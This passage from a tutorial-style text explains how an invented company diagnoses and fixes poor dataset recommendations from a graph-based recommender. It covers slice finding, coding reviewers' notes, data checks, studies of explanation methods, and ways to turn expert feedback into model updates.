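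RekomGNN's histograms and scatter plots show no such interval. A simple improvement would be to print the number of cases and an interval beside each percentage: 37 to 73 per cent of 25 items for the archive, and 4 to 16 per cent of 75 for the other sources. Printing the counts is important because people easily overlook them. In a small study for *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016), users treated even slight differences between charts as insights and often wrongly assumed that they were statistically significant, especially if they did not check the numbers on the axis.

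### Confirming a pattern on fresh cases

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. For the archive, a p-value of two in a million becomes two in ten thousand, which is still far below 5 per cent. But *VizRec* (2018) points out that standard corrections require the analyst to list the tests before seeing the data. A reviewer who chooses each chart based on the last one has no such list, and she is unlikely to remember every chart she glanced at and dismissed. Software could keep count for her. Zgraggen and colleagues found that correcting for all the comparisons, including those that led to no insight, could work about as well as checking against a separate dataset.

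According to *VizRec*, the simplest and safest method is to test a pattern on an independent sample that played no part in finding it. *VizRec* rejects this method for its own purpose, searching automatically through a huge number of charts, because each test would need its own share of limited data. The company has only a few patterns to test and 1,900 shown recommendations that nobody has rated, so the method would require only the reviewer's time.

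She should first write down the pattern, for example "the archive's datasets are poor more often than the others". She then rates 20 new recommendations from the archive and 20 from other sources, in random order and with the source hidden if possible. Suppose 10 of the 20 archive items are poor and only 2 of the 20 others. If the source made no difference, a gap at least this wide in the predicted direction would occur about seven times in a thousand. The archive's 50 per cent is a little below the original 56 per cent. A drop like this is typical, because a pattern that stands out among many is usually partly due to chance.

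Suppose she had also noticed that 8 of the 20 datasets with the longest titles were poor. She checks 20 new datasets with long titles and finds that only 4 are poor, the same rate as in the whole original sample, so she drops the idea that long titles are linked to poor datasets. Without this check, a developer might have spent days pursuing it. Pu and Kay (2018) recall in *The garden of forking paths in visualization* that the statistician John Tukey called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

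### Automatic slice finding

Software can also search for groups of cases on which a model does badly. Researchers call a group of cases that share a property a *slice*, and the search *slice finding* or *slice discovery*. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) tests an early tool, Slice Finder, on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's average loss, a penalty that grows with its errors, was 0.35 overall, but 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women.

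Slice Finder compares each slice with all the remaining data. It requires the difference to be statistically significant and also large enough to matter. It measures the second by the effect size:

φ = √2 × (L_s − L_r) / √(V_s + V_r)

L_s and L_r are the average losses in the slice and in the rest, and V_s and V_r are the variances of the individual losses. An effect size of 0.2 counts as small, 0.8 as large and 1.3 as very large. If the company gives each poor recommendation a loss of 1 and each suitable one a loss of 0, the average losses in the archive and the rest differ by 0.48, the variances add up to 0.32, and the effect size is 1.2. The gap between men and women in the census data had an effect size of only 0.28.

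Slice Finder starts with slices that have a single property, such as "from the archive", and adds a second property only to slices that have not already qualified. The user therefore sees "from the archive" rather than a long list of smaller groups within it. To limit false patterns, the software uses alpha-investing. It starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery, so nobody has to decide in advance how many tests to run. The user can browse the slices in a scatter plot of size against effect size, linked to a table.

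Slice Finder is more thorough than a person brushing by hand, but it needs a lot of data with known answers. The census test used 30,000 records, but the company has only 100 verdicts on shown items. Slice Finder also depends on somebody having recorded the right properties, a weakness that *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes in early methods. If the company didn't record the source system, Slice Finder could not find the archive.

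*Domino* (2022) turns images and text into lists of numbers so that an image and a matching description have similar lists. It then groups images that are similar both in content and in the model's errors, without needing anyone to label the groups in advance, and proposes a description of each group in ordinary language.

But a group that is easy to describe may still be misleading. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, with 15 computer science students. The students saw groups of 20 photographs in which a model had often failed to find an object, such as a giraffe or a train, and described the kind of photograph they thought caused the failures. Some groups were random errors, included as a baseline. The researchers found new photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct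 if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below average.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---:|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The number of photographs that fitted a description was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent for the two methods overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the errors and leave out photographs of the same kind that the model got right. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot produced.

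A person using a brush can make the same mistake by selecting only the poor recommendations and looking for something they share. Johnson and colleagues propose that tools help users find counter-evidence, meaning cases that contradict their idea. In the company's sample, these cases would be the 11 suitable datasets from the archive. If the reviewer can see how they differ from the 14 poor ones, she can describe the fault to the developer more precisely.

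Newer methods are designed to describe slices better or use human effort more efficiently. *GH-ESD* (2025), which analyses errors in images, first proposes an explanation and then tests whether errors become more common as cases fit it more closely. This avoids drawing a sharp line between cases inside and outside the slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes slices through concepts that the model uses, so the explanation relates to how the model works. It requires a special type of model and complete, accurate labels for those concepts. *CASPER* (2026) uses slices later, to decide which tests to run first after a system based on a language model is changed.

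In the approach closest to expert review, a person confirms whether an error belongs to a slice. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a public collection of online comments. The software learned to recognise a slice from a few examples, then requested labels for the comments it classified with the least confidence. For one slice, it reached 86 per cent accuracy with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. Accuracy can be misleadingly high for a rare slice, because software that always answered "no" would usually be right. A few hundred labels were enough for slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, but with some settings even 1,000 barely helped with slices based on readers' reactions, such as sadness. Comments within an identity slice probably share more vocabulary.

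### Grouping the written notes

Another way to find patterns is to read the reviewer's notes. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend a method from qualitative research. In the first step, *open coding*, the expert writes open-ended notes. Then, in *axial coding*, the team sorts the notes into types of failure and counts the cases of each type. Husain and Shankar call the sorting the most important step and suggest that a language model can help with it. If several things went wrong in one case, they advise beginners to record the first, since it may have caused the others.

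The notes on the 20 poor recommendations might fall into three groups:

| Problem in the note | From the archive | From other sources | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Figures are out of date | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong subject for this analyst | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Months are missing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The brush had grouped 14 archive datasets, but the notes show that only 12 have the same problem. The other two are on the wrong subject, and repairing the archive would probably not help with those.

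Notes can also reveal errors in the recorded features. The archive's files have today's date in the company's system, so brushing over the recorded dates would make many of the poorly rated datasets look new, while the reviewer describes their figures as old. Each finding would be puzzling by itself, but together they give the developer a good reason to check the dates.

The reviewer writes notes mainly about problems, so the count of 12 does not show how many archive datasets were suitable, and the team still needs the comparison with the rest. It can get both the count and the comparison by grouping the notes first and then brushing each group. The grouping is partly a matter of judgement, and the students in Johnson and colleagues' study often described the same photographs differently. A second person should try to sort some of the notes into the same groups before anyone relies on the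 counts.

### Spreading expert labels to thousands of cases

Once a team has defined its types of failure, software can learn to assign them to cases that nobody has read. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that does this in stages for explanations of a language model's internal activity. Researchers can break that activity into thousands of units, each of which ideally responds to one idea, and use other language models to explain each unit. The explanations may be wrong, and some units may not represent a clear idea. DECODE helps an expert tell these problems apart.

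The expert answers one main question per stage:

1. Do two similar units divide one idea arbitrarily? For example, one unit responded to words that begin with "sta" except for "state", which had a unit of its own.
2. Do the explanations match the texts to which the unit responds?
3. If they do not, did they miss a pattern in the spelling, did they miss a pattern in the context, or is there no clear pattern to explain?

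In each stage, the tool first shows the expert typical examples. As the expert labels them, a classifier learns to predict the labels, and the tool moves on to cases where the classifier's predictions are uncertain. In the last phase, it shows cases where the classifier's prediction has high confidence but differs from those of two other classifiers. The classifier then labels the remaining cases.

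Three experts each used the tool for about two hours on the same 16,384 units. They made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand, and the software made the rest. The main conclusion of all three was that the most common failure was a unit with no clear pattern. This is useful for triage because better instructions for writing explanations would not solve that problem.

The labels for rarer failure types were much less reliable. One expert found three units whose explanations had missed a spelling pattern, and the software extended the label to 70. Another found six, and the software extended the label to 1,187. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 units that one of the researchers had prepared with a language model's help. They used macro-F1, which averages performance over all the failure types and is 1 for perfect labels. The experts' own labels scored between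 0.60 and 0.65, and the labels spread by the software scored between 0.23 and 0.29. This gap is large, even though the reference set contained many difficult units and the software may do better on ordinary ones.

One expert also asked for a random sample of the units that the software had labelled with confidence. The tool already sent experts the cases on which the classifiers disagreed, but those would never include a mistake that all the classifiers made, and a random sample could. The company should check a similar sample if it uses software to sort its 1,900 unread recommendations.

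### Deciding what to investigate first

The company now has several patterns and limited developer time. It can rank the patterns by how common they are, how much harm they do and how easy they seem to repair. It should also include the 10 datasets that the system wrongly withheld. Suppose six of these are new datasets that few people have opened, and the other four have nothing obvious in common. With the earlier weights of 20 for a shown item and 80 for a withheld one, the order by frequency changes:

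| Pattern | Errors in the sample | Estimated errors among all 10,000 | Typical harm | Likely repair |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Out-of-date figures from the archive | 12 shown | 240 | A bad decision | Perhaps easy, as one import handles all the files |
| Missing months | 3 shown | 60 | A bad decision | Unclear, as the files have different owners |
| New datasets withheld | 6 withheld | 480 | Wasted time | Probably hard, as the model has little data on them |
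| Other datasets withheld | 4 withheld | 320 | Wasted time | Unknown |
| Wrong subject | 5 shown | 100 | Little | Unknown |

The company can rank the patterns without combining the columns into a single score, by putting those that could cause a bad decision first and ordering them by frequency. The archive then comes first, even though the withheld new datasets are probably more common. Chung and colleagues took a similar approach to the size of a slice and the severity of its errors. They considered combining the two into one score but rejected the idea because users would have no clear way to weigh one against the other. They preferred to fix one and rank by the other.

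The estimates are rough, since six errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with anything from about 220 to 1,000 wrongly withheld new datasets. The last column is even less certain, because nobody has yet found the cause of any of these problems. A developer could spend an hour investigating each of the top two or three before the company commits to a repair. In the archive's case, she can start by opening a few of the 12 files and comparing the dates inside them with the dates the model received.

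## Finding the cause: features, pre-processing or something else

Brushing and the reviewer's notes link many of the poor recommendations to out-of-date archive files, but they do not show why the model gave those files high scores. The cause could be a faulty import, a missing feature or a badly trained model, and each needs a different fix.

### Different causes can look the same

Maya has this problem in the first of Brumar and colleagues' scenarios. All the workbooks have low scores, and their features hardly differ. At least five faults would look like this on her screen:

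- The features are correct but uninformative. Two workbooks may have the same centrality and the same number of edges but cover different subjects.
- A join or transformation failed. For example, the software could not match the workbooks to their usage records and gave them all the same default value.
- There is too little activity data. If an analyst has opened only a few items, the model has little to learn from.
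- The model blurs neighbouring items together. A graph neural network repeatedly combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, and after too many rounds the nodes in one region become almost identical. Engineers call this over-smoothing.
- The cut-off is badly placed. The best workbooks may be at the top of the list, but with scores of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

The last two faults could keep the workbooks off the analyst's list regardless of their features, so the flat features might be a coincidence. Wrong labels in the training data or a badly chosen training objective could also be the cause.

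Brumar and colleagues suggest two warning signs of uninformative features: the model gives every database the same probability, and a database on the map of similar nodes is surrounded by other databases. But over-smoothing could also produce both signs. To tell the two causes apart, an engineer can compare the features that enter the model with the lists of numbers it produces. If the features vary but the lists hardly do, over-smoothing is probably the cause.

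A value that looks normal may still be wrong. In the table shown in the paper, one workbook is listed as zero steps from the starting node. Two different nodes must be at least one step apart, so the zero is probably a code for "no path". A reviewer who brushed the shortest distances would select this workbook as one of the closest items, when it may have no connection to the starting node.

### Tests in rough order of cost

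A developer should check the raw data first. This may take only minutes, and a data fault would distort the results of later tests.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the raw record with the model's input | The value is in the record but blank or wrong in the input | Pre-processing |
| | The value is in neither | A missing feature |
| Count blanks and impossible values in each slice | Most are in the failing slice | A failed join or transformation |
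| Check a sample of training labels | Many labels in the slice are wrong | Faulty labels |
| Compare the model with a ranking by popularity | The ranking does as well as the model | Uninformative features or too little activity data |
| Shuffle a feature, or remove it and retrain | The poor results hardly change | Probably something other than that feature |
| | The poor results improve | A misleading feature |
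| Add the information the expert used and retrain | The poor results improve | A missing feature |
| Compare scores with reviewers' verdicts | The order is right but the scores are too low or too high | Calibration or the cut-off |
| | The scores are wrong in only one slice | The data or labels for that slice |
| Train another kind of model on the same data | The errors disappear | The original model, for example through over-smoothing |
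| | The errors remain | The data, the labels or the objective |

The causes in the table are only likely ones, because two faults can occur together. For instance, a model may have both a broken date feature and a badly placed cut-off.

### Checking the data

In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a Google guide for engineers, Martin Zinkevich recommends checking that columns that should contain values do contain them. Where privacy permits, he also recommends inspecting the model's input by hand and comparing its statistics with those of the same data processed elsewhere.

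"Rules of Machine Learning" gives an example from Google Plus, a former social network. The software that prepared data for its "What's Hot" page dropped older posts, because the page was meant to rank fresh ones. Engineers copied the software for the main stream, where older posts still mattered, and the copy dropped them too. A developer who looked only for broken code might not have found this fault, because the code was working as designed for "What's Hot".

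Zinkevich also warns that a model can adjust to bad data and decline so gradually that nobody notices. Google Play once used a table that had been out of date for six months, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2 per cent.

The data can also differ between training and live use, so a developer who checks only the training data can miss the problem. *TFX*, which describes Google's platform for running machine-learning systems, reports that a few features were always present in Google Play's training data but always missing from the live system's logs. In a randomised comparison, removing this discrepancy raised the install rate on the store's main page by 2 per cent.

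Some transformations create blanks by design. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) converts each app's version to a number and treats any version that is not a plain number as missing, so 2.1.3 would become a blank. For two of its methods, the study then fills the blanks with the median. These steps are deliberate and documented, but a company could easily do the same to its dates without noticing. A check for missing values will find none after the blanks are filled, so the developer needs to look at the data before that step.

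### The missing dates in the invented archive

The developer in the invented company opens one of the 12 out-of-date files. The file itself has no date, but the archive's catalogue records that it was last used in March 2015. The model received today's date instead. She follows the record through pre-processing and finds that one step cannot read the archive's date format and leaves a blank. A later step replaces every blank with today's date.

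She then counts the blanks between those two steps for all 100 shown recommendations that the lead reviewer rated:

| Source | "Last used" date in the raw record | Blank after conversion | Share blank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old archive | 25 | 22 | 88% |
| All other sources | 75 | 3 | 4% |

If the 25 blanks had been spread at random, about six would have been in the archive. Software can help with this kind of check. *CURED* (2026) demonstrates a system that generates realistic errors in tables, cleans them and identifies the mechanism that produced them.

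All 100 dates are in the raw records, so they disappear in pre-processing. If the catalogue had not recorded them, repairing the conversion would not have helped, and the developers would have needed a new feature, such as the latest month in each file's sales figures.

The developer still can't conclude that the blanks caused the poor recommendations. Almost every archive item has a blank date, so any other fault specific to the archive would produce much the same table. The developer can compare the poor datasets with the 11 suitable ones from the archive. Suppose all 14 poor datasets and 8 of the suitable ones have blank dates. The catalogue shows that the 12 out-of-date datasets were last used in 2016 or earlier, while the 8 suitable ones were all used in the past year. The true dates would then separate the suitable datasets from the out-of-date ones, but the model received today's date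 for all of them.

She should also check the labels. If the company trains its model on which datasets analysts opened, a backup program that opens every archive file at night could have made the archive look popular in the training data. That would explain the high scores even if the dates were handled correctly. To rule it out, she can take 50 archive records labelled "used" and check whether a person opened each file.

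Software can search for wrong labels by finding items labelled differently from similar ones. But it measures similarity using the features, so a date fault could make it compare an archive file from 2014 with current sales tables. This is another reason to check the features first.

### Testing what the model uses

Comparing the model with a popularity ranking shows whether the model has learned anything beyond popularity. In Maya's second scenario, the model's scores rise with centrality, but that correlation does not show which method gives better recommendations. She could have reviewers rate the top items from both lists without knowing which list each came from. If they rated the popular items as highly as the model's, the other features would be contributing little for those users. If they rated the popular items higher, the model would be making the recommendations worse, and she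 should look for a fault in its training.

The developer shuffles a feature by randomly reassigning its values among the items, then rescores the items with the existing model. If shuffling the dates barely changes the scores, false dates probably did not raise the archive's scores. She should shuffle dates across the whole collection, because swapping them within the archive would mostly replace one false date with another.

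Removing a feature and retraining takes longer and shows only whether the model can do well without that feature. A model that relies heavily on the date may do just as well when retrained without it, because another feature, such as the number of recent openings, contains much of the same information.

To find out what information the model lacks, the developer can ask the expert how she reached her verdict. Six of the 10 datasets that the system wrongly withheld were new ones that few people had opened. If the expert recognised their value from the column headings, the developer could add the headings as a feature and retrain the model. If the scores of new datasets then rose while those of unsuitable ones stayed low, the headings were probably the missing information. If nothing changed, the model might have too few examples to learn how the headings relate to analysts' needs.

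Checking calibration requires no retraining, but it needs enough verdicts in each slice. Suppose the company treats the score as the probability that an item is suitable, and the 100 shown recommendations have an average score of 0.80, both in the archive and elsewhere. Eighty of the 100 were suitable, so the scores look accurate overall. But only 44 per cent of the archive's items were suitable, compared with 92 per cent of the others, so the scores were too high for the archive and too low elsewhere, and the two errors cancelled out in the overall figure.

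Raising the cut-off would not solve this. If the scores are spread similarly in both groups, a higher cut-off would remove good datasets from other sources along with poor ones from the archive. The cut-off is more likely to be the cause when suitable items consistently score above unsuitable ones but both are on the same side of it. To test for this, Maya could check whether the analyst's own workbooks score near the top of the 0 to 0.4 range.

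Zinkevich recommends starting with a simple model, such as logistic regression, partly because its probabilities are easier to check. On the training data, its average prediction for a group marked by a yes/no feature should be close to that group's average label. If the company's model were of this type and had a feature for "from the archive", the gap between 80 and 44 per cent would suggest that the live data differed from the training data, or that the labels measured something other than suitability.

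Training another kind of model often takes more resources than the other tests. To look for over-smoothing, a developer could train a graph neural network with fewer rounds of combining information from neighbours, or a model that uses the features without the graph. An improvement would suggest that the original model was at fault, but similar errors would not completely rule that out, since both models might have faults of their own.

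### What must happen before the cause is accepted

To confirm the date fault, the developer should repair the conversion, run the data through pre-processing again and retrain the model, changing nothing else. She should also retrain once or twice without the repair, because scores can vary by chance between training runs. If the score typically varies by 0.05 between those runs, a fall from 0.83 to 0.35 would be evidence that the repair worked, but a fall to 0.78 would not.

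She should write down her predictions before looking at the results:

- The 22 blank dates now match the catalogue.
- Most of the 12 out-of-date datasets fall below the cut-off of 0.5.
- Most of the 8 suitable archive datasets whose dates had been blank stay above it.
- Scores for the other sources change little.

If the dates are right but the scores hardly change, she has found a real fault but not the cause of the poor recommendations. If all the archive's scores fall together, the retrained model may be penalising the whole archive instead of using the dates. To confirm the pattern, she can repeat the check on the 20 new archive recommendations that the reviewer rated, which she did not use for this diagnosis.

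The developer can also test the suspected cause by reproducing the error. She can take some old datasets from other sources that have correct dates and low scores, replace their dates with today's, and have the original model score them again. If the scores rise above 0.5, a false date is enough to cause the error. This test needs no retraining, so she could do it first. Without such a test, she might see a chance improvement after retraining and wrongly conclude that she had found the cause.

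### An earlier case in an emergency department

*A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes the diagnosis of a hospital admissions model. Visualisation researchers worked for a year with a doctor and a machine-learning expert from NYU Langone Medical Center. The model used the drugs given to emergency patients to predict which of them the hospital would admit, so that staff could prepare beds earlier.

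The researchers' software explained each prediction by removing drugs from the patient's record until the prediction changed. At each step, it removed the drug whose removal changed the score most. The removed drugs formed the explanation. The experts could then group patients with the same explanation, look for groups with many errors and open the individual records.

One troublesome group of patients had received diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast medium used for scans. The team recognised from their medical knowledge that the drug was a problem because it shows that a doctor ordered a scan but not what the scan found. Three of the four kinds of model they tried had an AUC of 0.79 or 0.80. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The similar results suggest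 that the data limited performance more than the choice between those three models did. The fourth model scored only 0.52, so a poor choice of model could still be a serious fault. The cut-off of 0.531 was unlikely to be the cause, because the team had chosen it to minimise errors.

The team then collected data on 154,580 patients, including diagnoses. Before they added the diagnoses to the model, its AUC on the new data was only 0.68. A chart showed a large cluster of patients with the same score, and the explanations showed that these patients had no recorded medication. These patients made up about half of the test data, and the hospital had admitted about 11,400 of them. The team suspected a data-capture error.

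Excluding the patients without medication brought the AUC back to 0.80, so they accounted for most of the decline. Their records may still have been correct. The original data contained no such patients, and a model that uses only medication cannot distinguish between people who received none.

Adding diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88. However, doctors decide whether to admit a patient at about the time of the final diagnosis, so the model now depended on information that would arrive too late to be of much help, a problem engineers call leakage. The team concluded that the weaker model, which used only medication, was more useful. Any test that adds the expert's information must likewise use only information the system will have when it makes the recommendation.

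The tool made none of these changes. Krause and colleagues found that many of the problems required new features or better data, and that training a better model on the same data would not correct them. Their account is a single case study in which the people using the tool were also its authors, and it does not compare their diagnosis with one made without explanations. A simple count of patients with no medication would have revealed the largest anomaly.

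### Do explanations help people find faults?

Many tools explain a single prediction by listing the features that contributed most to it. In the invented company, such a tool might show that the dataset with a score of 0.83 ranked highly because somebody had used it recently. That explanation might seem sensible to a developer who didn't know that the dataset's figures stopped in 2014, but a reviewer who did know would see the mistake at once.

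Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on irrelevant signals, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. They asked 200 people to judge whether a model that identified dog breeds was reliable. When participants had no warning about the irrelevant signals, none of the three kinds of explanation tested helped them detect the fault. With a warning, only one kind helped, and only when the signal was visible. That kind measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so the user must already suspect that concept. Separate tests on the models showed that methods that highlight parts of an image can also suggest a fault in a model that doesn't have one.

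An explanation can point to a model's fault without leading people to reject the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a model on images of birds against the sky and dogs against bamboo, and the explanations correctly highlighted the backgrounds. But when 54 people assessed dog-breed models with several kinds of fault, some still recommended a model that relied on the background. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The explanations would have been little help in finding the wrong labels, because they looked similar whether a training image had the right label or the wrong one.

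In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to recordings of emotional speech so that a model would learn to rely on them. An explanation method then located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. The researchers say that this would reveal the model's reliance on coughs to a developer who did not know about it, but they did not test this with people.

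Accurate explanations can still be difficult to use. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs with highlighted regions and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each graph. Participants predicted 69 per cent of the classifications when the highlights were fully correct, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Accuracy was 54 per cent when only 70 per cent of the highlighted region was correct. The more worrying result for diagnosis is that only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct highlights could name the pattern that determined the classification. The participants were not domain experts, and the task was designed so that subject knowledge would not help, so experts might do better with familiar data.

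In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested 42 professionals with a deliberately weakened model of bicycle rentals. All saw charts of how each feature affected the predictions. When asked where the model was most wrong, they chose the correct range of values 33 per cent of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had warned them that the model was imperfect and had shown them the true rental figures during practice. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it cannot show how much the charts contributed.

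*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Olson and colleagues in which non-experts examined a program that played the video game *Space Invaders* but could not detect its own ship. Explanations that showed how the scene would have to change for the program to act differently raised the share of people who identified the flaw from 57 to 90 per cent.

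One reason for the mixed results may be that some explanations tell people little they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two studies of people working with an AI. Explanations helped people decide whether a text was deceptive, but did little to help them judge whether a review was positive or negative, where they added hardly any information people lacked. By this reasoning, a reviewer who already knows that a sales table is old would learn little from a list of its most important words, but could learn a great deal from seeing which date the model received.

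*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people became worse at spotting a language model's wrong answers as its explanations became more convincing. A developer therefore shouldn't choose an explanation tool just because reviewers say they like it.

The way developers prepare the data also affects explanations. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) examined SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its features. Common choices, such as recording age in ranges instead of exact years, changed how important a feature appeared. If the invented company changed its dates from days to years, the date's apparent importance might change even if the fault remained. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), researchers who look inside a model can also find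 several features that appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the true cause.

Developers want explanations that let them investigate their own suspicions. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed 10 practitioners and surveyed 31 model developers about methods that trace a prediction to its training data. The developers generally preferred to examine groups of training examples rather than single ones. In the company's case, it would be useful to know how the scores would change if the model were trained without the archive's records.

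*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers tested their explanations with people. Rachum and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which an AI coding agent uses an explanation method to repair a deliberately broken program, and the method is scored on how well the repaired program performs. They also propose comparing these repairs with ones made without any explanation, but they have not yet reported results.

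For now, explanations are most useful for suggesting causes that the easier checks have missed. The developer would still have to change the suspected feature and see whether the poor recommendations improve.

### When the objective is wrong

Sometimes the data and the model are sound, but the developers have trained the model for the wrong objective. Zinkevich gives the example of someone who searches an app store for "free games" and sees a joke app near the top. If the objective is to maximise installs and people install the joke app, adding a feature that identifies joke apps will not have the intended effect, because the app's high rank will not count as an error during training.

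Maya's wish for a wider range of databases may be a similar case. If the developers trained the model to predict existing edges, the objective may reward low scores for databases with no path to the user. Cleaner data could then make the model more accurate at predicting those edges without making its suggestions more varied.

An invented example shows why accuracy and diversity can conflict. An analyst's five highest-scoring datasets are all versions of the same regional sales table, and their probabilities of being suitable are 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84. If these probabilities are accurate, the expected number of suitable datasets is 4.33. Replacing the last one with a table of customer returns that has a probability of 0.60 lowers that number to 4.09. The mixed set may still be more useful, since a fifth version of the same table adds little. But the model scores each dataset separately,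 so its objective does not account for variety.

The developer can test for this kind of fault by checking whether the change the reviewer wants would reduce the model's error, as measured by the objective. If it would not, a better feature or a repaired import is unlikely to produce the change. The company first has to decide how much accuracy to give up for variety, and the lead reviewer and the analysts can judge that better than the developer.

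## Changing the model in response to feedback

Once the developer has found a likely cause, she has to decide what to change, and reviewers rarely specify this in their comments. If a reviewer writes "These figures are ancient", the developer could repair the import, add a label, penalize old files or hide them with a rule. Each change would affect a different set of recommendations.

### Data, loss function and parameter space

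Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, sort the options by the kind of feedback and by the part of training that changes. An expert can give *observation feedback* about particular cases, such as "this dataset is wrong for this analyst", or *domain feedback* about the subject in general, such as "old sales figures are no use for forecasts". The developer can respond by changing the data, the loss function or the parameter space. All three appear in the standard objective for training a model on labelled examples:

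θ̂ = arg min_{θ ∈ Θ} Σ_{(x, y) ∈ D} L(x, y; θ)

The training data D consists of examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y. The parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts, and Θ is the set of values they may take. The loss L penalizes wrong answers. The goal of training is to find θ̂, the parameters with the smallest total loss.

Two kinds of feedback and three kinds of change make six combinations. In the invented company they might look like this:

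| Feedback | Change to the data | Change to the loss function | Change to the parameter space |
|---|---|---|---|
| About single cases | Correct the label of a dataset the reviewer rejected | Penalise an error more if the reviewer called it harmful | Add a feature that separates the datasets she accepted from those she rejected |
| About the domain | Label unrated cases with a rule, such as "no sales table over two years old suits a forecast" | Penalise the model if a table's score rises with its age | Allow only parameters with which the score cannot rise with age |

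A new feature belongs in the last column because the model needs at least one more parameter to use it.

Different changes can produce the same model. For example, putting three copies of an example into D has exactly the same effect as multiplying its loss by three, because the loss of each copy is added to the sum. Chen and colleagues do not say how to choose between such changes. They also acknowledge that many of the methods they list were not designed with a domain expert in mind, so the taxonomy is more useful as a list of options than as evidence that the options work.

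One example is a lawyer who comments on a model that predicts reoffending. If she says that the data contain too few people from a minority group, the developer can collect more or, if that costs too much, give the existing records more weight. If she says that some factor usually matters little, the developer can generate data in which it is unrelated to the outcome, or penalise the model for being sensitive to it. If she has only "a general sense of what the model should not do", the developer can't change anything yet, but could show her pairs of cases, ask how the model should treat each pair, and work out a constraint from her answers. An expert may also say that nobody should use a model for this purpose, and updating the model can't resolve that objection.

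### One request, three changes

Chen and colleagues also describe a public official who reviews a model that scores project proposals for funding. The official wants the score to rise with the area's population. Suppose the model gives a proposal from a town of 20,000 people a score of 0.55 and an identical proposal from a town of 60,000 a score of 0.45.

The developer could change the data. She would look for the records from which the model learned this pattern, such as those from a year when grants were open only to small towns. She could then remove that year, or add funded proposals from larger towns, and retrain. This is the best choice if the records misrepresent normal funding decisions, but elsewhere in the data, the score may still fall as population rises.

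To change the loss function, she could add a penalty:

L′ = L + λR

R measures how far the model breaks the official's rule. For this pair it could be 0.10, the amount by which the smaller town's score exceeds the larger town's. The developer chooses λ to set how much the rule matters compared with fitting the records. This method works with almost any kind of model, but *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) points out that penalising pairs of examples generally doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule for pairs outside the sample.

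She could change the parameter space to exclude every model that breaks the rule. In a logistic regression, she would require the weight on population to be zero or more. In a neural network, according to *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), non-negative weights combined with suitable activation functions (the steps between the network's layers) guarantee that the output never falls as the inputs rise. But if she restricted the whole network this way, the score could also never fall as the project's cost rose. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) states that most networks with built-in constraints either lose flexibility or perform poorly because they are needlessly complex.

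Even a guarantee that the score never falls with population may not give the official what he asked for. If the records favour small towns, the best logistic regression that satisfies the constraint will give population a weight of zero, so the score won't rise with population either. The developer would then have to ask the official how much population should count, and the official may not have thought about it.

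### Choosing a practical change

Repairing pre-processing is the natural choice when the raw records are right but the model receives something else. In the invented company, 22 of the 100 shown recommendations that the lead reviewer rated came from the archive and had lost their dates, so there would be about 440 among all 2,000 shown recommendations. Correcting one conversion restores all of those dates without any new labels. The developer must make the same repair in the software that prepares data for live recommendations, or the model will train on true dates and then receive false ones.

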